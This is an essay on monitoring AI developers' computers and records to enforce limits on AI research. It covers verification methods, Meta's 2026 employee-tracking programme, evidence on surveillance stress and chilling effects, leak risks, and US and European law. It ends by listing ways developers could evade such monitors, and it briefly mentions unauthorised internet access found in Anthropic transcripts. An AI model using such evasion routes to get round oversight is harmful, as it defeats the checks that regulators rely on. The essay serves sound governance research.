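Recomputation is the most important training check that doesn't carry over to developers' machines. Rerunning a stretch of training with the same weights, data and settings gives nearly the same result, but a day of notes, messages and code edits has no expected result to check against. Accounting for all the machines also fails, because a developer can buy a second laptop in any electronics shop.

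Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that an approved AI model had read an employee's logs and found nothing forbidden. At the 2024 speed, proving that a 13-billion-parameter model had read one employee's logs would keep about seven A100s busy around the clock. This assumes that a workstation produces 6 MB of logs a day, the average at the organisation mentioned earlier, and that a token is about four characters. Checking a random 1% of the logs would require about 340 chips for 5,000 employees, which a large company could afford, but the check would miss most small violations.

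Commitments transfer best. A company could send the overseer a hash of every new entry in its code store, job scheduler and AI agents' logs as its servers created them, without installing anything on laptops. If the overseer later asked about a particular week, the company would have to produce the original records, which an AI auditor in a sealed room could read before returning one of its four answers. The company couldn't secretly change past records, but it could leave things out from the start.

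## What would monitoring cost employees and companies?

A company that sent an overseer only hashes of its logs would still have to collect the logs, which would contain employees' private messages and company secrets. Meta's experience in 2026 shows how staff can react to such collection and how easily a company can mishandle the data.

### Meta's tracking programme

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would install software called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took periodic screenshots. Meta wanted to teach AI agents how people use computers, down to choosing an option from a dropdown menu, and the program was unrelated to safety. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, the software covered temporary and permanent staff and ran in approved programs and websites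 such as Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code. Meta said it would not use the data to judge anyone's performance. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told employees that they couldn't opt out on a work laptop. Staff in Europe were exempt because EU privacy law does not permit such monitoring, according to Carolan's *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (2026).

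By May more than 1,600 Meta employees had signed a petition that opposed the programme and warned that the data might leak. In early June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026).

Three weeks later the petitioners turned out to be right, when an employee reported that anyone at Meta could open the collected data. The company paused the programme on 22 June. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that 45,000 database tables were exposed, including complete AI prompts, private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (the most serious) to 5, according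 to Quartz (2026). Bosworth told staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. One employee pointed out that thousands of staff had looked at personal tax and medical information on their work computers, according to Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* (2026).

In mid-September the programme was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it but indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company had not said whether it ever trained a model on the data. More than 1,800 people had signed the petition, equal to about 2% of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees worldwide, although the programme covered only those in the United States.

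Monitoring for forbidden research would have a better justification than Meta's monitoring did, and some of Meta's staff objected mainly because they feared they were training their own replacements. But an overseer looking for small experiments and written-down ideas would want much the same records. It also couldn't let employees pause monitoring for 30 minutes or make it optional, as Meta did, because evaders would use the pauses and anyone with something to hide would decline to be monitored. Employees would have to rely on the overseer to handle the data well, which Meta failed to do.

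### Stress, performance and trust

The best summary of how monitoring affects workers is *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a meta-analysis that pools earlier studies covering 70 independent samples. It reports each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
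|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Breaking workplace norms | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. In studies of real workplaces rather than laboratories, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16. If an employer monitored half its workforce and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of that size would mean that about 56% of monitored employees had above-average stress, compared with 44% of the others.

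The correlation between monitoring and stress also varies widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation has a standard deviation of 0.18 between studies, so roughly 95% of workplaces would fall between −0.24 and 0.46. Monitored staff would be less stressed than their unmonitored colleagues in some workplaces and much more stressed in others. One apparent reason is that employers use the results differently. The correlation was 0.27 when the monitoring system gave workers feedback on their work and −0.02 when it didn't. If a monitor looked only for forbidden AI research, there would be no reason for it to give feedback on productivity, so its correlation with stress might be closer to the lower figure.

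This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from jobs very different from AI development. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and research in real workplaces has concentrated on call centres. Nearly all the workplace studies also compared existing groups or relied on surveys, so their findings may reflect stressful employers being more likely to monitor their staff.

Software that manages workers as well as monitoring them is linked to much worse outcomes. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, a survey of 592 drivers and 378 warehouse workers, found that those under the heaviest algorithmic management were about twice as likely to report psychological distress as those under the lightest. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the management or the distress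 came first.

There is less evidence about trust. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 European online crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks over the internet, in three waves. It found that surveillance by algorithm undermined workers' trust and their sense of being treated fairly, especially when they felt the algorithm ignored the context of their work. An AI researcher might feel the same about a program that flags a few lines of code without taking their purpose into account.

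Employees may work worse and object more when an AI monitors them than when a human does, even if AI auditors have privacy advantages. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran four experiments comparing people who believed an AI was watching them with people who believed a human was. In two of them, participants invented theme park attractions during a video call. The "AI" was an account the researchers had set up, and in both groups the watcher complained partway through that participants weren't producing enough ideas. Participants who believed the watcher was an AI then did worse on the task and criticised the surveillance more.

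Thinking up theme-park rides resembles research more than answering calls does, but most of the participants were students and the sessions lasted minutes. The experiments also had no unmonitored group, so they can't show the overall effect of monitoring. In the fourth experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre, and the difference shrank when the researchers presented the AI as a way to help workers improve, a description that would hardly fit an overseer's software for enforcing a ban.

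### Would researchers stop writing things down?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities because they fear the consequences of being watched. The strongest recent evidence comes from *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers contacted 827 Swiss internet users 19 times over six weeks and randomly chose each time whether to show them an account of how companies or governments collect data. People felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details when they had seen more of these accounts. But people who saw more of them over the whole six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer, which suggests that the effect may fade.

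The experiment measured only comfort, but Festic and colleagues also cite studies of how people behaved after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell significantly, as did Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries. Later that year, the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed more than 520 American writers. One in six had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance, and 24% had avoided certain subjects in phone calls or email, according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Worry was probably at its highest then, so soon after the revelations.

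Scientists have reacted similarly to political pressure. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) surveyed 82 researchers and interviewed 30 after critics publicly called their government grants a waste of taxpayers' money. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, a quarter said they had dropped entire topics, and four said they had moved to more secure jobs. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers were responding to a public controversy rather than monitoring software, but they are the closest match to AI researchers in this evidence.

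AI researchers would have reason to be cautious about what they write down if the rules were as vague as the draft treaty's. An engineer who wasn't sure whether an idea was restricted might leave it out of the notes or discuss it only in person. Safety researchers could be among the most affected, because they have to describe a dangerous method to warn others about it. This caution would also make oversight less effective, since workstation monitoring only works if people keep writing things down.

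### What the records would give away

The same records contain most of what a company would want to hide from competitors. Different parts of the development system expose different secrets.

| Where the records come from | What they could expose | Who could gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations | Plans, unpublished ideas, passwords, personal information | Rivals, thieves, blackmailers |
| Code stores and AI agent logs | Training methods, how staff prepare data, experiments that failed | Rivals |
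| Job schedulers | How many experiments a company runs, how large they are and when they finish | Rivals, investors |
| Telemetry from AI chips | When large training runs start and how often chips fail | Foreign governments |
| Sealed rooms for re-running work | Weights and training data | Thieves, foreign governments |

Officials and contractors would receive the records lawfully, but a contractor who reviews one company's code might later work for another.

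Weights are easier to protect than ideas in one respect, because they are enormous. At one kilobit per second, a rate within what Cankaya would tolerate from AI servers, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak. A ten-page description of how to train it, at 3,000 characters a page, would take four minutes. So limiting how fast data can leave a building does little to protect training methods, and a screenshot of an engineer's notes could contain one.

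The records of failed experiments may be the most valuable to a rival. Finding out which ideas still work at scale is the expensive part of the research, and a competitor with those records could skip it.

### One store for many companies

If an overseer collected records from every frontier company, hackers could steal them all in a single breach. Suppose there are five companies, and each has a 5% chance of losing its records to hackers in any year. If the breaches are independent, all five would lose their records in the same year about once in 3 million years. If an overseer with the same 5% risk also kept copies of everything, all five would lose their records about once in 20 years. Each company's own risk would nearly double, to 9.75%, because hackers could get its records from either place. If the overseer's risk were only 1%, each company's risk would be about 6%, but one breach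 of the overseer would still expose all five.

Governments have failed to protect similar data before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The government had collected the records to decide whom to trust with secrets, and they included forms listing people's debts, mental-health treatment and foreign contacts.

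Attackers can also break in through the monitoring software itself. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a program that companies and US agencies use to monitor their networks. Its maker, SolarWinds, estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the update, although the hackers exploited only a small share of them. A compulsory monitor would be an especially good target because it would run with high privileges on every frontier developer's computers, and a flaw in one copy would probably exist in all of them.

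### Could leaks speed up a race?

A leak might also make AI development more dangerous. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend three of those months on safety tests. If a leak of its methods lets the rival catch up by four months, finishing the tests would put the company a month behind, so it has a reason to cut them short. Fear of a leak could have a similar effect, because a company that expects its rivals to learn about a discovery within weeks has an incentive to use it immediately.

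The effect could go the other way. Companies might spend less on research if they expected others to copy the results. Monitoring can also calm a race by showing each side that the other isn't about to pull ahead. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs to each other without limiting them, and argues that this warning could reduce the harm done by surprise. He thinks the agreement would appeal to the country in the lead only if it doubts that its lead will last.

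Whether monitoring reassures rivals or speeds up a race between them probably depends on what the records contain. Chip telemetry mostly shows whether a company has started a large training run. Knowing that it hasn't reassures rivals and gives them little help in copying its work. Workstation records mostly show how the company trains its models, which helps rivals copy it and doesn't reassure them. The danger of speeding up a race is therefore a stronger objection to monitoring laptops than to monitoring data centres, though nobody has tested any of this on AI companies.

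### Distrust between states

The problem is worse between governments, and arms-control researchers have studied it for longer. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. A state will sign an agreement only if it can see enough to catch the other side cheating without revealing so much that it becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no arrangement meets both conditions. For example, a country that wants to prove it keeps no banned weapons at its bases has to reveal where the bases are, which gives the other side a list of targets. States also have reason to suspect inspectors of spying, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff.

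Vaynman argues that the trade-off disappears when a state can monitor from outside without the other's consent, because the agreement then reveals nothing new. Satellites can already find very large data centres, so an agreement about those could rely partly on monitoring that needs no consent. Satellites can't monitor laptops, so everything an overseer learned from workstations would depend on access that the other country had granted, and nearly all of it would be sensitive.

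When a state needs access, Vaynman thinks an agreement is easier to reach if both sides can demonstrate exactly what a monitoring device collects. For AI, this would mean letting the monitored country inspect the monitoring software. But inspection could weaken the monitoring, because evaders who understand the software can fool it more easily.

Daley expects these problems to feed one another:

1. A country that fears spying restricts the data it will provide.
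2. With less data, the other side is less sure that the country is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

Better AI doesn't necessarily help protect secrets, because a system that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at working out other secrets from the same data. Even a series of simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. The country also has to worry about what future systems could extract from the overseer's stored records.

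Daley gives the example of the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks. An AI agreement could similarly cover large data centres and leave out research.

China and Nvidia have already had a dispute of this kind over AI chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, a less powerful model made for the Chinese market, contained back doors. The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia denied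 having any back doors, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He did accept optional software that the user controls.

The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, but Nvidia couldn't prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors had no hidden function. If US law required exported chips to include a reporting mechanism, as the Chip Security Act could, China would no longer have to guess whether they had one. Chinese companies would have another reason to buy Chinese chips, which no American mechanism could monitor.

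The United States has been just as suspicious of foreign software on ordinary computers. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans because it believed the Russian government could use the company to collect sensitive data. A workstation monitor would need roughly the same access to a computer as antivirus software, so neither country seems likely to accept the other's monitor on its engineers' laptops.

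### Ways to reduce the harm

The simplest way to reduce the burden on employees and companies is to collect less data. Screenshots are among the most personal records and made up at least 60% of the data in the earlier estimate for 5,000 workstations, so dropping them would help both. But the overseer would lose much of its evidence about ideas and notes. Monitoring fewer people would also reduce the data collected. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of monitoring at work, recommends focusing on the kinds of insider who create the risk, including those who do so by accident, instead of watching everyone. At an AI company, this might mean the few hundred people who design training methods. But an outside overseer couldn't let the company choose them, and the people on the list would have the strongest reasons to censor themselves.

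Deleting records quickly would limit both what a thief could steal and what investigators could find. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it could not have found out in August about the unauthorised internet access in January.

If each company kept its records on its own premises and the overseer could ask only limited questions about them, there would be no central store, and a single breach would be much less likely to expose every company. Sharing with foreign officials would also be less worrying. This would not protect employees from misuse of their data inside the company. The data that Meta exposed was all on Meta's own systems, where the victims' colleagues could read it. A company could also still leave records out.

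Daley wants designers to go further and let the monitored side check what an overseer collected, kept and passed on. He also wants researchers to test how much a monitor reveals when someone queries it many times and combines the answers with other data. He describes it as conjecture that this could work for AI data centres against a hostile state. It looks harder still for workstations, because the same sentence is often both the evidence of a violation and the secret to be protected.

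A law could forbid the overseer to use the records for anything except enforcing the AI rules. This would prohibit the uses that seem to cause the most stress, since monitoring was most strongly linked to stress where workers received feedback on their performance. It would also stop a tax office or immigration agency from searching the data. A law would be harder to abandon than a company's promise, though Meta's staff objected even after Meta had promised not to use the data to judge them. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would ignore the law. It may also do little to reduce self-censorship. The scientists in Kempner's study kept all their funding and had the support of the agency that paid them, but a quarter still gave up topics.

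## Would compulsory monitoring be lawful?

No court has ruled on a law requiring AI companies to install monitoring software, so the best guide is past rulings on records such as hotel registers and truck drivers' logbooks. In the United States, the most relevant parts of the Constitution are the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches; the First, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech; and the Fifth, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. These amendments restrict the government, not private employers, so Meta's voluntary screen recording raised no constitutional question, but a law requiring the same recording would raise several.

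### When a cloud provider becomes the government's agent

The most detailed analysis is about AI chips rather than laptops. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) considers what the US government could require of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent computing power to AI developers.

A private company can search its customers' files without involving the Fourth Amendment, unless it acts as the government's agent. The Supreme Court has never set a clear test for when a company is an agent, and regional appeals courts use different ones. Some ask whether the company mainly wanted to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others treat the company as an agent if the government compelled the search.

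The closest precedent is the law on child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online platforms to report any they find but doesn't require them to look for it, and several appeals courts have held that platforms that search voluntarily are not government agents. The Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). A cloud provider could therefore probably report a large training run it already knows about without becoming a government agent, but it would probably become one if a statute made it inspect its customers' training data. There is no public sign that the big providers inspect this data now, so they would struggle to show an independent business reason for starting.

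The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that when software flags a file and no employee looks at it, officials who open the file go further than the company did and may therefore need a warrant. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have disagreed, so an AI filter that passed its alerts straight to an overseer might be lawful in Texas and unlawful in California.

### Encryption and the expectation of privacy

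If the provider is an agent, its inspection counts as a search when it violates an expectation of privacy that courts consider reasonable. All three big providers offer encryption and confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the provider even while the chips are processing it. Lu argues that using these tools is the digital equivalent of locking a briefcase, and courts already protect locked briefcases.

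The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create this protection, because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Lu cites the reply that someone with enough knowledge can translate a language or solve a simple code, while nobody can guess an encryption key. Courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud.

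Another obstacle is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied it to the phone numbers a person dials. Lu expects courts to treat a customer's computing purchases and usage logs the same way but protect encrypted content.

The Supreme Court has since strengthened the second half of that prediction. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the court held that police conduct a search when they use a geofence warrant to obtain phone location data from a company. Police use these warrants to request data on phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. The court compared location history to emails and documents, which people reasonably view as their own even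 when Google stores them. A developer's code on a rented server looks a lot like a stored document. But *Chatrie* doesn't forbid such searches. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable.

Providers might try to avoid all this by writing monitoring into their terms of service. Courts disagree about whether accepting such terms counts as consent, and Lu notes that none of the three companies says in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement.

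### Forced decryption and forced opinions

A provider that can't read its customers' data would have to write new software to comply with an order to inspect it. Lu argues that this would be compelled speech, for these reasons:

1. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, including the source code of encryption programs.
2. The providers publicly promise privacy, and their encryption is part of how they express that position. Building a back door would force them to contradict it.
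3. The government can compel a message like this only if the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. National security is a compelling interest, but a back door into every customer's data is not narrow when only a few customers might be training a dangerous model.
4. Those few could encrypt the data themselves or split up the work, so the back door might not even help.

The argument that code is speech is the least secure part of Lu's analysis. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling to that effect, and many courts protect code only when it expresses ideas, not when it simply performs a task. A court nearly decided the issue in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way. The argument also wouldn't help much against workstation monitoring, because the government could supply the software and the company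 would only have to install it.

Reporting requirements raise a smaller speech problem. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. The time, duration and size of a training run probably qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers probably doesn't.

Lu therefore considers it permissible to require objective usage figures and customer details, but not the contents of customers' data, subjective judgements about models, or the breaking of encryption. The permissible information is also the least useful, because a usage total is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

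### What the government tried in 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mostly stayed within what the law permits. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and it called for cloud providers to tell the government when foreign customers trained models that could be used for malicious activity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the cloud provisions. Providers would have reported that a training run existed, along with the customer's name, address, payment details, and email and IP addresses.

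The proposal was riskier where it covered models with "capabilities that could be used to aid or automate" malicious cyber activity. It let the Commerce Secretary decide how to determine whether a model had these capabilities, so Lu thinks it could have led to providers looking at training data. But the proposal only covered runs that the provider knew about, and it didn't require scanning.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule kept part of its legal basis because it also rested on an order from his first term. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025. Neither measure would have put software on developers' computers.

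### The exception for closely regulated industries

Compulsory monitoring could be lawful even if it counts as a search. Courts let officials inspect some heavily regulated businesses without a warrant, on the theory that anyone who chooses to run such a business accepts inspection.

The most useful example is the Seventh Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). Federal law has limited truck drivers' hours since 1935, but drivers recorded those hours on paper and could easily falsify them. In 2012 Congress ordered the government to require electronic logging devices that connect to the truck's engine. The resulting rule covered an estimated 3.5 million drivers. A drivers' association sued, arguing among other things that the devices were an unconstitutional search.

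The court upheld the rule without deciding whether the device itself carried out a search. It classed trucking as a pervasively regulated industry because of its history of regulation, the breadth of the rules and the danger to the public. It then applied a three-part test:

- The government must have a substantial interest, which here was road safety.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary, which they were because drivers so often falsified paper logs.
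- The programme must limit inspectors enough to substitute for a warrant. Officials could read only the device's data and could use it only to enforce the rules on hours.

The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2017, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017), so the ruling is final.

This is encouraging for AI monitoring because the government compelled people to install a device that reports on their work, to enforce a rule they had been evading with paper records. But the device recorded only basic facts such as time, mileage and location when the engine started, when the driver's status changed and once an hour on the road, and it gave the location only to within a mile. The government didn't store the data. When the drivers argued that a properly automatic device shouldn't need any manual input, the court replied that this might require constant video, which would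 be "breathtakingly invasive". The court was interpreting what Congress meant, not the Constitution, but its remark suggests how judges might react to software that takes a screenshot every minute.

The main limit on the exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to police on demand, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. The court struck down the inspection rule because an owner couldn't ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing punishment. It left the duty to keep the records in place.

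The court also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, thought the decision appeared to narrow the exception for such industries. But the trucking case came a year later, so *Patel* hasn't stopped lower courts from applying the exception to other industries.

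### Is AI development closely regulated?

| Factor | Trucking | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| History | Federal limits on driving hours since 1935 | A few years of mostly voluntary federal measures and some state disclosure laws |
| Breadth of rules | Drivers, vehicles, repairs, accident reports, insurance and hazardous loads | Few rules about how companies do research |
| Danger | Logging devices expected to prevent 26 deaths a year | Possibly far greater, but uncertain, and most AI work is harmless |

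On the first two factors, a court today would probably not find AI development closely regulated. A monitoring law couldn't easily change that by itself. In *Patel*, the justices remarked that Los Angeles had wisely not argued that its inspection rule itself made hotels closely regulated.

The better argument for monitoring is that AI development is dangerous. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Supreme Court warned against making the age of the regulations decisive, because the government could then never inspect a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. AI companies whose own leaders warn of catastrophe would find it awkward to argue that their work isn't dangerous. But the Court also said in *Patel* that a business isn't intrinsically dangerous just because criminals can misuse it, and that reasoning fits most AI development fairly well.

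Congress could make a monitoring mandate more likely to survive in court by first creating a licensing system for the few companies that train frontier models, with regular inspections and detailed safety rules. Monitoring software added to that system would be more like the truckers' devices, but monitoring every machine-learning engineer would still resemble the hotel case.

The three-part test could also be an obstacle. Courts would almost certainly accept the government's interest, but a ban on research that "significantly" improves capabilities would give inspectors a lot of discretion, which the test is meant to prevent.

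### Employees and foreign inspectors

Employees would have a weaker Fourth Amendment claim than their company. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that an employer could consent to a government search of a worker's office computer. But consent has to be voluntary, so the government couldn't rely on it if the law had forced the company to give it. Employees whose only complaint was that they felt less free to write things down might be unable to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that people can't sue over a surveillance programme just because its existence discourages them from speaking.

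A treaty wouldn't remove the constitutional limits, since an international agreement can't override the Bill of Rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private companies, but the law Congress passed to implement it requires US officials to get a warrant if a company refuses. An AI treaty would probably need a similar procedure, which is hard to reconcile with continuously sending data to foreign officials.

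### Trade secrets in the overseer's hands

A company's other main complaint would be that the government had taken its trade secrets. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data before they could sell a product, and the EPA could publish some of it and use it to judge rivals' applications. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data.

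The court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed them over:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about keeping test data secret | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would protect designated trade secrets | Publishing or using them could be a taking |
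| After September 1978 | The EPA could publish or use the data on stated terms | No taking |

An AI monitoring law should therefore specify in advance who will see the records and what they may do with them. Breaking a promise of secrecy would cost the government more than never making one. Even then, the usual remedy is compensation, so a company might win a large payment without stopping the monitoring.

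*Monsanto* supports compulsory monitoring less than it seems to, because the company was trading its data for permission to sell a hazardous pesticide. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers, since selling raisins isn't a special benefit that the government can grant in return for property. A licence to release a dangerous model resembles the pesticide registration, but a rule that nobody may do AI research without sharing their code looks closer to the situation in *Horne*.

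It also matters whether the overseer only reads a secret or passes it on, because a secret loses its legal protection once it reaches people with no duty to keep it. The pesticide law barred the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without consent, and made wrongful disclosure by its staff and contractors a crime. A treaty body that included officials from a rival state would struggle to offer similar protection.

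The first test of these ideas in AI is under way. Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing in part that the law takes its trade secrets. On 4 March a federal judge refused to suspend the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

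Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary like this gives away anything valuable, because companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for specific details, such as a recipe. Workstation monitoring would collect those details. But Hattingh suggests that disclosure only to regulators might serve some of the same public interest, and a secret shared only with a regulator keeps much more of its value.

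### Europe's limits on monitoring staff

European law restricts monitoring by employers as well as by governments, which is why Meta left its European staff out of its tracking programme. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for monitoring identifiable employees.

Consent is a poor legal basis for monitoring employees. Under the GDPR they have to give it freely, and the regulation's preamble warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance of power. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer freely. Consent would work only in exceptional cases where refusing had no bad consequences, so it can't justify compulsory monitoring.

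A legal obligation would be a better basis, but it has to come from EU or member state law, serve a public interest and be proportionate. An American statute or a request from a treaty body wouldn't be enough unless European legislators wrote it into their own law.

Workstation monitoring would struggle most on proportionality. A proportionate measure has to help achieve its aim, go no further than necessary, and intrude no more than its benefit justifies. Chip measurements, code-store logs and in-house auditors intrude less on employees, and nobody yet has evidence that workstation monitoring catches violations these methods miss.

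Two cases from 2017 show how judges apply these ideas to staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had dismissed him after reading his private messages. It told national courts to check whether employers had given advance notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In the German case, an employer had secretly logged a web developer's keystrokes and taken regular screenshots. The Federal Labour Court ruled the logging unlawful because the employer had no concrete suspicion of serious wrongdoing. Staff would know about compulsory monitoring software, which would help its defenders, but it would still record people whom nobody suspected.

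The number of people covered matters too. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store records of nearly everyone's communications, partly because it included people with no link to serious crime. In 2020 the court accepted that governments could order this kind of blanket storage for a limited time when they faced a serious threat to national security. A scheme for a few thousand frontier researchers would be easier to defend on numbers than either of these, but it would record far more about each person.

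### Three designs ranked by legal risk

| Design | Legal risk | Best argument in its favour | Most likely reason to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage totals from cloud providers | Low | Factual records that providers already keep | Reports become detailed enough to reveal customers' experiments |
| Sealed logs that officials open on suspicion | Medium | Companies keep the records and can object before anyone reads them | The law makes companies record far more than they do now |
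| Continuous capture of screens and code | High | AI development is a closely regulated industry | It collects content from everyone, with no chance to object |

Usage totals fit Lu's line, the phone-number precedent and probably European law, since a total needn't identify any employee. Frontier companies that own their data centres would have to report their own usage, since they have no provider to do it. Banks already report large transactions under a law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1974. De Mello Barreto notes that the court relied partly on the law's focus on specific categories of transaction and on officials being unable to get at the records directly without legal process.

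The sealed-log design draws on the same case. The company would store the records and send the overseer only hashes. If the company objected to an official reading the records, a judge or other neutral decision-maker would have to approve the request. *Patel* left a similar record-keeping duty in place, and the Seventh Circuit treated the search in the trucking case as happening when officials review the data, not when the device records it. The legal risk depends mostly on what the logs contain. Companies already keep code-repository histories and AI agents' transcripts, but keystroke and screenshot records would be new and much more personal.

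Opening logs only on suspicion would weaken the technical schemes, which rely on random checks to catch developers nobody suspects. US law offers a partial solution. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court said inspectors could get a warrant without suspecting a particular business if they had chosen it under a neutral plan. A published lottery for selecting log entries might meet that standard, though no court has considered one.

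Continuous capture would almost certainly need the exception for closely regulated industries, because a live feed gives a company no chance to challenge a particular demand. The government would then have to explain why it couldn't use sealed logs instead. Los Angeles argued that giving hotels time to object would let them falsify their registers, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. The argument would be even weaker against an AI company that had already sent the overseer hashes of its records, since the overseer could detect any later change.

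## How could developers escape monitoring?

Even a lawful monitor covers only the machines, jobs and people that its rules name. To get around one, developers could use a machine it doesn't cover, stay under the limits, split work between providers, disguise the work, interfere with the monitor, move abroad, or win an exemption. Their choice would depend on what they wanted to hide. An engineer with a new idea needs only a spare laptop, while a company training a frontier model in secret needs thousands of chips, the electricity to run them and staff who keep quiet.

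### Using an unmonitored machine

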